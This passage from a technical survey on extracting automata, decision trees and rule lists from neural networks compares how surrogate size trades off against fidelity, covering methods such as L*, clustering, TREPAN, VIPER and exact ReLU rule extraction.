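The networks for balanced parentheses also forced L* to keep adding states, but these states were easy to understand. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 words each, made of letters and parentheses nested up to 11 deep. They ran L* on both for up to 400 seconds, once with their own search for counterexamples and once with random sampling. The sizes in this table follow from the depth reached, since depth d takes d + 2 states:

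| Network | Source of counterexamples | Depth reached | States for that depth | Fidelity on training words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden vectors | 8 | 10 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random words | 2 | 4 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | hidden vectors | 8 | 10 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random words | 3 | 5 | 94.19% |

Here the additional states clearly improved fidelity. A search guided by the hidden vectors found each new counterexample in one to 14 seconds. Random sampling took 33 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU and 232 seconds to find its third for the LSTM, because few random words are balanced and deeply nested. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the network as a black box but still search in a more directed way than random sampling, using the learner's latest automaton to choose test words.

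Anyone who has seen the automata for depths 2, 3 and 4 can draw the one for depth 5. However many states these automata have, the reader only has to understand one step and how often it repeats. By contrast, the first seven states of the counting network's automaton don't help the reader predict the other 111.

The regular growth didn't last for the GRU. Its next-to-last counterexample was a word with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepts. L* then proposed an automaton that resembled one for balanced parentheses but was no longer correct to any depth. The change in growth can be seen in the list of counterexamples but not in the number of states.

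### Dividing up the hidden vectors in advance

Older extraction methods don't use counterexamples. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions once, treat each region as a state, and run the network to see which region follows which. Omlin and Giles's 1996 method cuts every dimension into the same number of equal intervals. When Weiss and colleagues applied it to their 54 networks, with two intervals per dimension and a limit of 50 seconds, no extraction finished. The unfinished automata lack many transitions, so they give no output for a word that needs a missing one. Coverage is the share of words for which an automaton gives an output.

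| Network | Letters | Target states | States with L* | States with fixed intervals | Coverage at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 50 units | 3 | 5 | 5, 5, 6 | 4,497, 4,558, 4,485 | 50.73% |
| GRU, 50 units | 3 | 10 | 11, 11, 155 | 4,598, 4,582, 4,586 | 15.73% |
| LSTM, 50 units | 5 | 5 | 68, 59, 115 | 1,956, 1,973, 1,962 | 0.03% |
| LSTM, 500 units | 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 359, 366, 366 | 0% |

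The automata for the larger networks are smaller only because those networks run more slowly, so the method explored fewer regions before time ran out. Coverage of words of length 50 was zero for every group except one, where it was 2.66%. With a 1,000-second limit, the automata often had more than 60,000 states but still covered almost no words of length 1,000.

On the words they did cover, these larger automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues explain that nearly every hidden vector may have landed in a region of its own, because two intervals in each of 50 dimensions make 2^50 regions, about a million billion. Such an automaton would be little more than a record of the words the method had already run through the network.

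A common alternative is to cluster the vectors that actually occur. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of seven small languages over 0 and 1, such as the words without 000. They used k-means to sort the vectors into K clusters, turned each cluster into a state, and then removed redundant states. They trained ten networks per grammar and tried every K from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per grammar. All 130 gave a fully correct automaton for the simplest grammar, words containing only 1s, but only half did for the third grammar. The average over all seven was 75%. Most failures came from small values of K, because an automaton can't have more states than there are clusters.

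Even some of the automata that Wang and colleagues counted as correct were larger than the textbook ones. They had six, five and seven states for the third, fourth and seventh grammars, instead of five, four and five. The added states handle words of fewer than three symbols, which were missing from the training data, so these states reflect how the researchers chose that data rather than the grammar.

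Clustering can keep automata small by discarding rare transitions, which L* does not allow. If vectors in one cluster lead to different clusters after the same symbol, Wang and colleagues keep only the most frequent transition. Rare behavior then disappears from the automaton, which stays small even if the network has many exceptions. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses a stricter procedure that tries up to 65 thresholds, then a threshold of zero, and abandons the extraction if a conflict remains.

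Discarding rare transitions lowers fidelity, which is easy to overlook if one measures only accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with nine hidden units, which made no mistakes on test words of up to 15 symbols. The automata extracted from these networks were wrong, but agreed with the networks on 93% and 98% of the test words. On words of 20 to 200 symbols, the automata made fewer mistakes than the networks. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible way to process long sequences better than the network can. But an auditor who wants to know what the network does with long sequences would get the wrong answer from these automata.

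One of their other networks shows how far apart the two can be. After 40 passes through the training data for words without 000, it was right about every test word of up to 15 symbols but only about 1% of words of length 200. The automaton extracted from it was right about all of them, so the two agreed on only about 1% of the long words. (The table with these numbers labels them as errors, but the discussion treats 1.0 as a perfect score.)

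More recent clustering results on the same benchmark look almost perfect. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, record a network's hidden vectors on a set of words, arrange the words in a tree, and merge tree nodes whose vectors point in similar directions. For the seven Tomita grammars, this gave automata with one to four states and a reported fidelity of 100%. The sizes depend partly on convention, because the automaton rejects any word for which it has no transition and so needs no separate state for failed words. All but one of the networks had learned their grammar perfectly, so the automata had few exceptions to miss.

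### When the network itself becomes simpler

The automaton extracted from a network that makes no mistakes on its training data may be tiny or huge. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network on all binary words of up to ten symbols to output whether the number of 1s was odd, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. Two words shared a state if the network gave them the same hidden vector.

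At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then expanded into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training word. A full tree of depth ten has 2,047 nodes. At about the time training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. From then on the network was right about words of any length, and van Rossem and Saxe tested it on words of up to 10,000 symbols. The tree and the finite automaton fit the training data equally well. An automaton extracted at the tree stage would be huge because the network had memorized its examples, and no better search or clustering could make it both small and faithful.

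The final automaton still had far more than the two states the task needs, but the extra states were redundant, and merging them left the two-state automaton with no change in any output. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) gives a smaller example, in which the hidden vectors of a network for the third Tomita grammar formed eight clusters that reduced to the five states of the textbook automaton. An automaton extracted from hidden vectors can therefore be larger than its outputs require. This can't happen with L*, which never proposes redundant states.

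Van Rossem and Saxe found that merging depended on the training set being large enough and the network's initial weights small enough. The change was abrupt: networks that didn't merge states fitted the training data with a tree and did no better than chance on words of length 100, while those that did were perfect. This may partly explain why Weiss and colleagues got five states from one network and 150 from another that had the same design and did equally well in training, though nobody has tested that explanation on their networks.

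### Automata from transformers

Transformers don't update a single internal vector as they read, so they have no obvious equivalent of an automaton's current state. Adriaensen and Maene instead use the vector from which the transformer computes its output, and otherwise follow the method of Weiss and colleagues, with a limit of 30 seconds. They extract Moore machines, automata whose states can carry more labels than "accept" and "reject". They trained three small one-layer transformers on each of seven languages, with 10,000 words for each, and tested them on words about three times as long.

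Nineteen of the 21 extractions returned the target machine, nearly all within a third of a second. Extraction succeeded every time for five of the seven languages, including balanced parentheses with a nesting limit of one or two. The two failed extractions, from one transformer for words that begin with 1 and one for words with an odd number of 1s, ran until the time limit. Adriaensen and Maene describe the resulting machines as large but don't give their sizes.

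On the odd-number task, none of the machines was faithful on long words. The other two extractions took less than a quarter of a second and returned the two-state target, although the transformers start making mistakes well before the end of a test word. The search apparently ended before it reached words long enough to trigger those mistakes. On the last ten symbols of the test words, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 45.8% for the target machine. The one large machine must account for the whole difference, so it did about 11 points better than the two-state target would have done on the same transformer. But with two possible outputs, a coin toss would agree about half the time. For the transformer trained on words that begin with 1, the large machine brought no measurable gain on the last ten symbols.

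The most informative machines in this study were smaller than the intended ones. Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on valid words, which is how language models are usually trained. For the language of words that contain only 1s, these transformers were wrong about all of the last ten symbols of the test words. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on all of these symbols, and extraction took about 0.06 seconds. These machines lacked the target machine's state for words that have already broken the rule, because training had never included such a word. The one remaining state accepts everything, so a reader can easily see that the transformer did not learn to reject words containing a 0.

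## How large do extracted trees and rule sets become, and what does the size buy?

Researchers could compare an extracted automaton with the textbook automaton for the task. Trees extracted from networks usually can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the smallest tree that matches the network. For a simple enough network, though, we can work out the best possible fidelity at every tree size, and that curve helps us interpret the published figures.

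### Following a diagonal with a staircase

Suppose the loan network approves an applicant whenever income is above debt, where both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. The boundary between "approve" and "refuse" is the diagonal of the square. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only cut the square into rectangles, so its boundary is a staircase around the diagonal.

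One such tree splits the income axis into n strips of equal width and tests debt once in each strip, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. It approves applicants below this height and refuses those above it. In each strip, it disagrees with the network on two triangles whose short sides are 1/(2n). Their combined area is 1/(4n²), which gives 1/(4n) over all n strips. The tree has two leaves per strip, so with L = 2n leaves it disagrees with the network on 1/(2L) of the applicants.

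No tree of this kind with L leaves can do better. Suppose a leaf contains a stretch of the diagonal that covers a width d of the income axis. Since the leaf is a rectangle, it also contains the square of side d that has this stretch as its diagonal. The network approves half of this square and refuses the other half, but the leaf gives a single output, so the two disagree on an area of at least d²/2. The widths for all the leaves add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each width is 1/L, so the total disagreement is at least L × (1/L)²/2 = 1/(2L).

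| Fidelity | Leaves | Nodes | Gain from one more leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 19 | 0.45 points |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 0.02 points |
| 99.9% | 500 | 999 | 0.0002 points |

Cutting the disagreement to a tenth always takes ten times as many leaves. The network's rule fits on one line, but a refinement loop would always find another counterexample here.

Someone has to choose a point on such a curve. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the goal as minimizing the surrogate's unfaithfulness plus λ times its complexity, where λ sets how heavily complexity counts. If each added leaf must raise fidelity by at least 0.1 points, the best staircase has 22 leaves and a fidelity of 97.7%.

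Reducing a tree's disagreement with the model takes more leaves as the number of relevant features grows. If the boundary is a slanted plane through a cube, disagreement falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of leaves, so halving it takes four times as many leaves. If the slanted boundary depends on ten features, halving it takes about 500 times as many. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a related effect for local surrogates, which imitate a network only near one input. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or dropped once the network had more than two or three layers. The paper attributes this to the trees' one-feature splits, which fit curved boundaries badly.

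A rule list can follow the diagonal too: refuse if income is at most 0.1, otherwise approve if debt is at most 0.2, otherwise refuse if income is at most 0.3, and so on. Nine such rules and a final "otherwise approve" reach 95%. Another list reaches 95.5% with five rules, because each rule joins two conditions. If a condition could compare two features, the single rule "approve if income is above debt" would match the network everywhere.

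### TREPAN: growing the worst leaf first

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, the best-known early method for extracting trees. In an ordinary tree learner, each split divides the training examples among more leaves, so the lowest splits are based on only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a leaf and running the network on them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split.

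TREPAN also decides which leaf to split next. For each leaf it estimates two numbers, the share of inputs that reach the leaf and the fidelity of the tree on those inputs, and computes

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity).

The result is the share of all inputs on which that leaf's prediction differs from the network's. In the earlier loan example, the first tree approved every applicant with an income above 30 and refused the rest. The "approve" leaf covered 70% of applicants and differed from the network on 20% of them, so its priority is 0.14. The "refuse" leaf covered 30% and differed on 10% of them, so its priority is 0.03. TREPAN would split the "approve" leaf first, as in that example's table.

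Trepan also saves nodes by allowing tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The test "at least 2 of 3" replaces five ordinary tests, and the saving grows quickly with n. To express "at least 5 of 10", an ordinary tree needs 462 leaves, and a set of plain if-then rules needs 252 rules with five conditions each. Neurons that add up weighted inputs often compute something close to such a count. Craven and Shavlik found in earlier work that methods describing each neuron with plain if-then rules typically produce rule sets far too complex to understand.

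TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once it estimates, with a 5% risk of being wrong, that the network gives the same output for at least 95% of the inputs there. It also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set to 15 internal nodes, or 16 leaves. They limit the size because, in some domains, it may take very large trees to describe a network with high fidelity.

TREPAN was tested on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognizing DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. Size here means the average number of internal nodes, and symbols are the conditions inside them.

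| Task | Fidelity | Internal nodes | Symbols | Internal nodes of a C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned its trees from the true labels without using the network. On the protein data, its tree had 155 internal nodes and classified 90.3% of the test examples correctly, while TREPAN's had ten and classified 91.4% correctly. Part of the difference in size arises because a TREPAN node can test several conditions, and the ten nodes contain 36 in total. On two of the other tasks, the two kinds of tree have about the same number of conditions, and on promoters TREPAN's has twice as many.

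The 85.7% fidelity on promoters is surprising, because the trees average 9.2 nodes, so at least some stopped below the limit after every leaf had passed the 95% check. But that check uses inputs that TREPAN generates by drawing each feature's value separately. Features in real DNA sequences are correlated, so a tree can agree with the network on nearly all of the generated inputs and on far fewer of the real ones. If that happened here, a higher node limit would not have helped much, because TREPAN would not have added nodes to the trees that had already stopped.

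### More samples at the same size

Bastani and colleagues also label made-up inputs, but they draw them from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which can capture some of the dependence between features. They compare their trees with those from CART, a standard tree learner, trained on the original examples with the network's outputs as labels. Their trees had higher fidelity in every comparison, though often only slightly. The F1 scores were 0.956 for their tree and 0.949 for CART's on a breast cancer network, and 0.997 and 0.964 on a skin disease network.

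They also plot fidelity against size for the diabetes forest and for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, neither of which is a neural network. At every size plotted, their trees had higher fidelity than those produced by CART or by "born-again" trees, an older method that also labels invented inputs. That method draws inputs at random and throws away those that don't reach the leaf in question, so it finds few new examples deep in the tree. A large tree may therefore have low fidelity only because the algorithm had too little data to place its lower splits.

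More data also made independently extracted trees more alike. Two diabetes trees had the same test at 52% of their nodes with 2,000 samples per node, and at 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. Two surrogates of the same size can therefore copy a model about equally well but contain different tests.

At 31 nodes, the trees had substantially higher fidelity than rule lists and decision sets (unordered collections of if-then rules). This comparison doesn't settle which form is better, because the algorithms for rule lists and decision sets needed continuous features cut into bins. Binning turned the four features of the cart-pole task into 28, and Bastani and colleagues suspect that this made the rules overfit. The decision set algorithm couldn't handle the diabetes data, which has 384 features.

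Small extracted trees are enough for some uses. *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a companion workshop paper by Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), describes a random forest that predicted whether a cancer would return within 24 months but had wrongly been given the time until its return as a feature. Ten trees of seven nodes each were extracted from the forest, and that feature appeared in all ten, at the root in six. In a second case, neural networks classified wines by origin, half of them well and half badly. The presence of the feature "chlorides" in the top three layers of the extracted tree was an almost perfect sign of a bad network.

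Other findings appear only in larger trees. For a forest that predicts students' grades, gender appeared in seven of ten extracted trees, always on the fourth or fifth level. A seven-node tree has only three tests, so none of them can be on the fourth level. In the groups of students for which gender mattered, changing it moved the forest's prediction by 0.44 to 0.77 points out of 20. An auditor who asked for a seven-node tree would have missed this effect, even if the tree's overall fidelity was high.

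### Trees that imitate controllers

A controller's outputs affect which inputs it sees next, so imitating one calls for a different kind of loop. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts decision trees from networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. It builds on an older algorithm called DAGGER. In each round, DAGGER lets the current tree control the system, records every situation the tree reaches, labels these with the action the network would have taken, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. When the tree's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations, the next round's data covers them.

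DAGGER treats every disagreement as equally important. The new algorithm, VIPER, uses the network's estimates of future reward and trains mostly on situations where a wrong action would be costly. On the video game Pong, where the score runs from −21 to 21, Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
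| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, adding 96 nodes raises the score from 0 to 20, and gaining the last point takes another 642 nodes. DAGGER's trees are four to 27 times larger than VIPER's for the same result, probably because they use nodes on situations where any action would work. Every row comes from the same kind of loop, and the size of the surrogate depends on which disagreements the loop tries hardest to repair.

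VIPER trains a new tree from scratch in every round and returns whichever tree did best in validation. The 769-node tree came from a run of 80 rounds with ten games each. Bastani and colleagues don't report how tree size changed from round to round. They also set a maximum depth, between 4 and 16, so the trees couldn't grow freely as the data accumulated.

These figures are scores, and a tree can score well without high fidelity. Bastani and colleagues give the extreme example of a long corridor with the best prize just off a spot near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The trained policy walks left and turns off at that spot. A policy that always goes left agrees with it everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the full prize despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

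In the 2017 workshop paper, two 31-node trees imitated the same cart-pole controller, which earns the maximum reward of 200. The tree extracted with active sampling matched the controller on 86.8% of test situations and earned 190. The CART tree matched it on 83.8%, only three points less, but earned 35.6. A seven-node tree extracted with active sampling still earned 152, using a rule with two conditions, one on the pole's speed and one on its angle.

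Tree sizes differ greatly between tasks. VIPER needed three nodes for its version of the cart-pole task, though with a different network and a slightly different goal from the earlier controller. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. This tree outputs numbers instead of choosing among a few actions, so it has to approximate smooth changes with flat steps, like the staircase on the diagonal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's large trees are explainable only in the sense that one can always list the tests behind a single action.

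A tree may grow very little when one repair covers a whole region of inputs, as an example in the VIPER paper shows. For a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that never lost in 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to check whether the tree could lose from any permitted start. The solver found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. The original network did not fail there. After examining the failure, they added one test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. The whole check took under five seconds. The proof covers only losing, so the repaired tree may still disagree with the network in many situations where either action is fine.

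### One branch for each start that lacks a proof

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) look for a short program that is provably safe and resembles the network without imitating it closely. The program works like a rule list. Each branch has a condition on the system's current state and an action that is a weighted sum of the state variables.

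The algorithm picks a possible starting state and fits a weighted sum that imitates the network on runs from the surrounding area. A solver then tries to prove that the system stays safe under this formula. If the proof fails, the algorithm halves the size of the area and tries again. If it succeeds, it also gives a region of states in which the formula is safe, which becomes the condition of a new branch. The algorithm then looks for a possible starting state outside all the regions found so far. A counterexample here is a starting state that no proof covers yet, whether or not the program and the network agree there. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, because the areas can shrink without limit.

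For 11 of the 15 control systems, a single branch was enough. The largest systems were among these:

| System | Variables | Branches | Possible terms in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 70 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 4 | 495 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 | 4,845 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 7,315 |

The last column is included because branch counts understate the size of these programs. Each condition is a polynomial of degree up to four, and the number of terms it can have grows quickly with the number of variables. The published program for the pendulum has three branches and 45 numerical constants, 39 of them in the conditions. The oscillator's program has the fewest branches possible, but hardly anyone could check by hand whether its one condition holds.

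A single weighted sum was enough when the program only had to keep the pendulum from falling over. The program needed three branches when Zhu and colleagues counted any swing beyond 23 degrees as unsafe, because the tighter requirement made each proof cover fewer starting states. The program's size therefore depends on what one wants to prove, whereas the size of an exact surrogate would depend only on the network and the surrogate's form.

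The programs copy the networks only loosely. On the cart-pole task, the program alone took about 1,913 steps to bring the system to rest, while the network took 681 with the program as a backup. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the network act and use the program only when the network's next action would leave the proven region. On the pendulum, the network alone failed in 60 of 1,000 runs. When the program was added, it stepped in 65 times over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each and prevented every failure. A few branches were enough for a safety guarantee, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the program and network choose the same action.

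### A guarantee that allows some mistakes

Most methods keep growing a tree until it fits the network's outputs on the training examples, or until it hits a size limit. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, ask how many examples are enough if the tree may get a few of them wrong. Suppose a tree from a collection of |H| possible trees disagrees with the network on at most k of m random examples. Their theorem states that its error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

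m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H| (k + 1) / (δ ε^k)) + k.

The idea resembles the stopping rule for random testing in Angluin's work. A tree with a large error is unlikely to make only a few mistakes on a large sample, and the formula sets the sample size m so that probably no such tree in the whole collection does. Allowing more mistakes makes it easier for a bad tree to pass, so m has to grow with k, the number of mistakes allowed. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and trees of ten internal nodes, the formula requires 265 examples if no mistakes are allowed and 319 if five are.

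The theorem assumes that some tree in the collection matches the network exactly, which is rarely true of real networks, but the argument doesn't need this because it only concerns trees that do well on the sample. More seriously, the printed proof leaves out a factor for the number of ways the k mistakes can fall among the m examples. Restoring it changes little at these settings. Taking the paper's count of possible trees as given, a direct calculation for 18 internal nodes and 15 mistakes gives about 494 examples instead of 479.

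One study extracted decision trees from four language models in the BERT family, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. Each sentence described a person by birth period, place and occupation, and the trees predicted whether the model would fill the gap with "he" or "she". For all four models, trees with 18 internal nodes made no mistakes on their training examples, and trees with ten made at most five. Trees with three or six internal nodes met the limit on mistakes only when that limit was raised.

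Occupations made up most of the tests, and the most common rule was "nurse" leading to "she". There are eight occupations, so a tree that uses only occupation needs at most seven tests. Matching at least one of the models took more than ten tests, so that model also depends on birth period or place. A tree that is allowed a few mistakes can leave out these details and keep the occupation pattern.

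The guarantee is weak because ε = 0.2 corresponds to only 80% fidelity. It is also unnecessary in this experiment because the template yields only 360 different sentences, fewer than the sample size the formula gives for 18 nodes and five or more mistakes. Running the model on all 360 would give the exact fidelity with less effort. The formula becomes useful when there are too many inputs to list, as with the five years of payment histories in the loan example.

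### Different measures of size and fidelity

Where a study varies the size of its trees, the first few nodes achieve the most, on Pong and the cart-pole task as on the diagonal. The rest of the picture is hard to put on one scale, because the studies measured different things:

| Work | Size counts | Match measured by | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik (TREPAN) | internal nodes and symbols | share of equal outputs | real examples held back from training |
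| Bastani and colleagues (active sampling) | all nodes | F1, share of equal outputs or squared error | real examples held back from training |
| Bastani and colleagues (VIPER) | all nodes | reward | runs with the tree in control |
| Zhu and colleagues | branches | safety, time to settle | simulated runs, plus a proof |
| Ozaki and colleagues | internal nodes | number of unequal outputs | the examples that the tree was built from |

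Some of these differences are easy to remove. A tree with 15 internal nodes, TREPAN's limit, is the same size as the 31-node trees used by Bastani and colleagues if every test has one condition. On the diagonal, a tree of this size would reach 96.9%. TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes but more conditions, and their fidelities of 86% to 96% come from tasks with 13 to 64 features, so we can't tell from those figures whether the trees were close to the best possible.

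Other differences remain after any conversion. A tree that makes no mistakes on the examples it was built from may still make some on new ones, whereas TREPAN's fidelity was measured on new examples. Rewards can't be converted into fidelity, as the corridor and the two cart-pole trees show. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) uses yet another unit, the number of one-split trees that make up its surrogate by weighted vote. Several of these trees may repeat the same test with a different weight, so the count can exceed the number of distinct rules a reader has to learn.

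The test inputs matter as much as the unit, as with the loan tree that two lenders tested on different applicants. Vidal and Ferry point out various options between agreement on a finite set of points and agreement on every possible input.

Each published size is what one algorithm found, and a smaller tree may do as well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, still don't give the best performance for their size. Vidal and Ferry suggest a way to find the highest fidelity that a tree of each size can reach on a given dataset, at least for small problems. The method labels the data with the network's outputs, then uses a solver to search for the best tree of each size.

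## How large would a surrogate with no disagreements have to be?

The staircase on the diagonal never reaches 100% fidelity, but the single test "income is above debt" does. So the size–fidelity curve can reach 100% at a finite size if the surrogate's tests suit the network. For the most common kind of network, one can get suitable tests directly from the weights. These tests give a surrogate with no counterexamples, and its size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest exact surrogate that uses the same kind of test.

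### One linear rule in each region

Most modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. An inactive neuron (one with output 0) contributes nothing to the next layer, and an active one passes on its sum. So as long as the same neurons are active, the whole network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The list of active and inactive neurons is the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a region.

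Suppose a loan network has one hidden layer of three such neurons. Its inputs are an applicant's income and debt in thousands of dollars. Neuron A computes income − 30, neuron B computes debt − 20, and neuron C computes income + debt − 60. Each outputs its result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network approves the applicant if 2A − 2B − C is above 10.

| Active neurons | The network approves if |
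|---|---|
| none | never |
| A | income is above 35 |
| B | never |
| A and B | income is above debt + 15 |
| A and C | always |
| B and C | never |
| A, B and C | income is above 3 × debt − 30 |

Three neurons have 2³ = 8 possible patterns, but only seven occur here. C can't be the only active neuron, because when A and B are inactive, income is at most 30 and debt is at most 20, so they never add up to more than 60. No other choice of weights would give all eight patterns with two inputs, because each neuron switches on along a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, which is seven for three lines. With three or more inputs, all eight patterns can occur.

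A tree that tests in turn whether A, B and C are active has seven leaves, one for each region. Three of the regions need one more test to determine the output, so this tree needs ten leaves to copy the network exactly. A smaller tree can also do this. Working through the table shows that the network approves exactly those applicants whose income is above 35, above debt + 15, and above 3 × debt − 30, so three tests and four leaves are enough. No tree with tests of this kind can have fewer than four leaves, because the boundary between "approve" and "refuse" has three straight pieces with different slopes, and each needs its own test.

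The ten-leaf tree is larger because it splits where the network's formula for the score changes. Neuron C switches on where income and debt add up to 60, which changes the formula at that line, but the output mostly stays the same. Counting a network's regions therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of an exact surrogate.

With a second hidden layer, the tree keeps testing neurons in the same way. Inside each region made by the first layer, a second-layer neuron switches on along a straight line, but the line differs from region to region. Each neuron adds a level to the tree, and each level can double the number of branches, so m neurons allow up to 2^m leaves. Geometry often rules out most of them. With two inputs and two layers of five neurons, the first layer makes at most 16 regions and the second cuts each into at most 16, for at most 256 leaves instead of 1,024.

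### Exact trees for networks with ten hidden neurons

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, built such trees with the algorithm EC-DT, which turns every path through the tree into a rule and deletes any rule whose conditions contradict each other, like the one for C alone. All their networks had two hidden layers of five neurons. They compared EC-DT with C5, an ordinary tree learner that tests one feature at a time, and with a hybrid, Extended C-Net. The hybrid trains an ordinary tree on the outputs of the last hidden layer and translates its tests back into weighted sums of the inputs.

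The table gives the average number of rules, with fidelity in brackets. EC-DT's fidelity was 100% on every task. In the first task the network decides whether a point lies outside a circle, and in the last two it steers a simulated sheepdog.

| Task | C5 | Extended C-Net | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 38.7 (97.5%) | 11.1 (98.6%) | 13.4 |
| Occupancy | 2.5 (99.95%) | 2.1 (99.96%) | 13.5 |
| Banknotes | 12.1 (98.9%) | 3.9 (99.8%) | 45.7 |
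| HIGGS | 86.4 (84.9%) | 43.1 (86.8%) | 109.9 |
| Sheepdog, collecting | 791 (94.2%) | 137 (99.5%) | 232 |
| Sheepdog, driving | 1,098 (92.7%) | 347 (98.3%) | 282 |

On banknotes, raising fidelity from 99.8% to 100% takes about 42 additional rules, more than ten times as many as it takes to reach 99.8%. On the driving task, the exact rule set is smaller than either approximation, because one-feature tests need many steps to follow slanted boundaries.

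The exact rule sets are more complex than their rule counts suggest. Each EC-DT rule has nine to 11 conditions, about one per hidden neuron, and each condition can combine all the inputs. For the collecting task, 232 rules with nine conditions each make about 2,100 conditions. Each condition has four weights and a threshold, so the rules contain roughly 10,000 numbers. The C5 rules for the same network have about 3,900 conditions, but each has one feature and one threshold. The network itself has four inputs, four outputs, and only 79 weights and constants. The exact rules contain more than a hundred times as many numbers because each rule repeats the network's arithmetic for its own region.

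The complete trees may have been even larger. Nguyen and colleagues pruned all the trees before counting, and they measured fidelity on test data or sampled situations, which may not cover every region.

### Exact rule lists for categories

If every feature has only a few possible values, there are finitely many inputs and an exact rule list always exists, at worst with one rule per input. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts networks with such inputs into rule lists without running them on any data. It finds the combinations of feature values that switch on each neuron in the first layer, then combines these rules layer by layer until it has a list for the output. The networks had hidden layers of six and three neurons. The lists contain only the rules for a positive output, and any input they don't cover gets a negative one.

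Lal and Mithal also made a shortened version of each list by dropping the rules that matched no training example.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Same, on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
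| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the adult income data, the first 553 rules reach 99.2% agreement with the network, and the other 12,249 add the last 0.8 points. The full list is about seven times as long as a list with one rule for each of the 1,793 distinct positive training examples. Most rules in the full list describe what the network would do with people who never appeared in the training data.

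On the nursery data, dropping 38 rules, or one in seven, lowers overall fidelity by only 1.5 points, but fidelity on the test cases that the network gets wrong falls to 53.1%. A plain tree trained on the network's outputs reached 87.5% on these cases. The network is wrong on only 1.2% of the test data, so these two figures are based on few cases. Still, an auditor using the shorter list to look for errors would lose much of what the full list contained.

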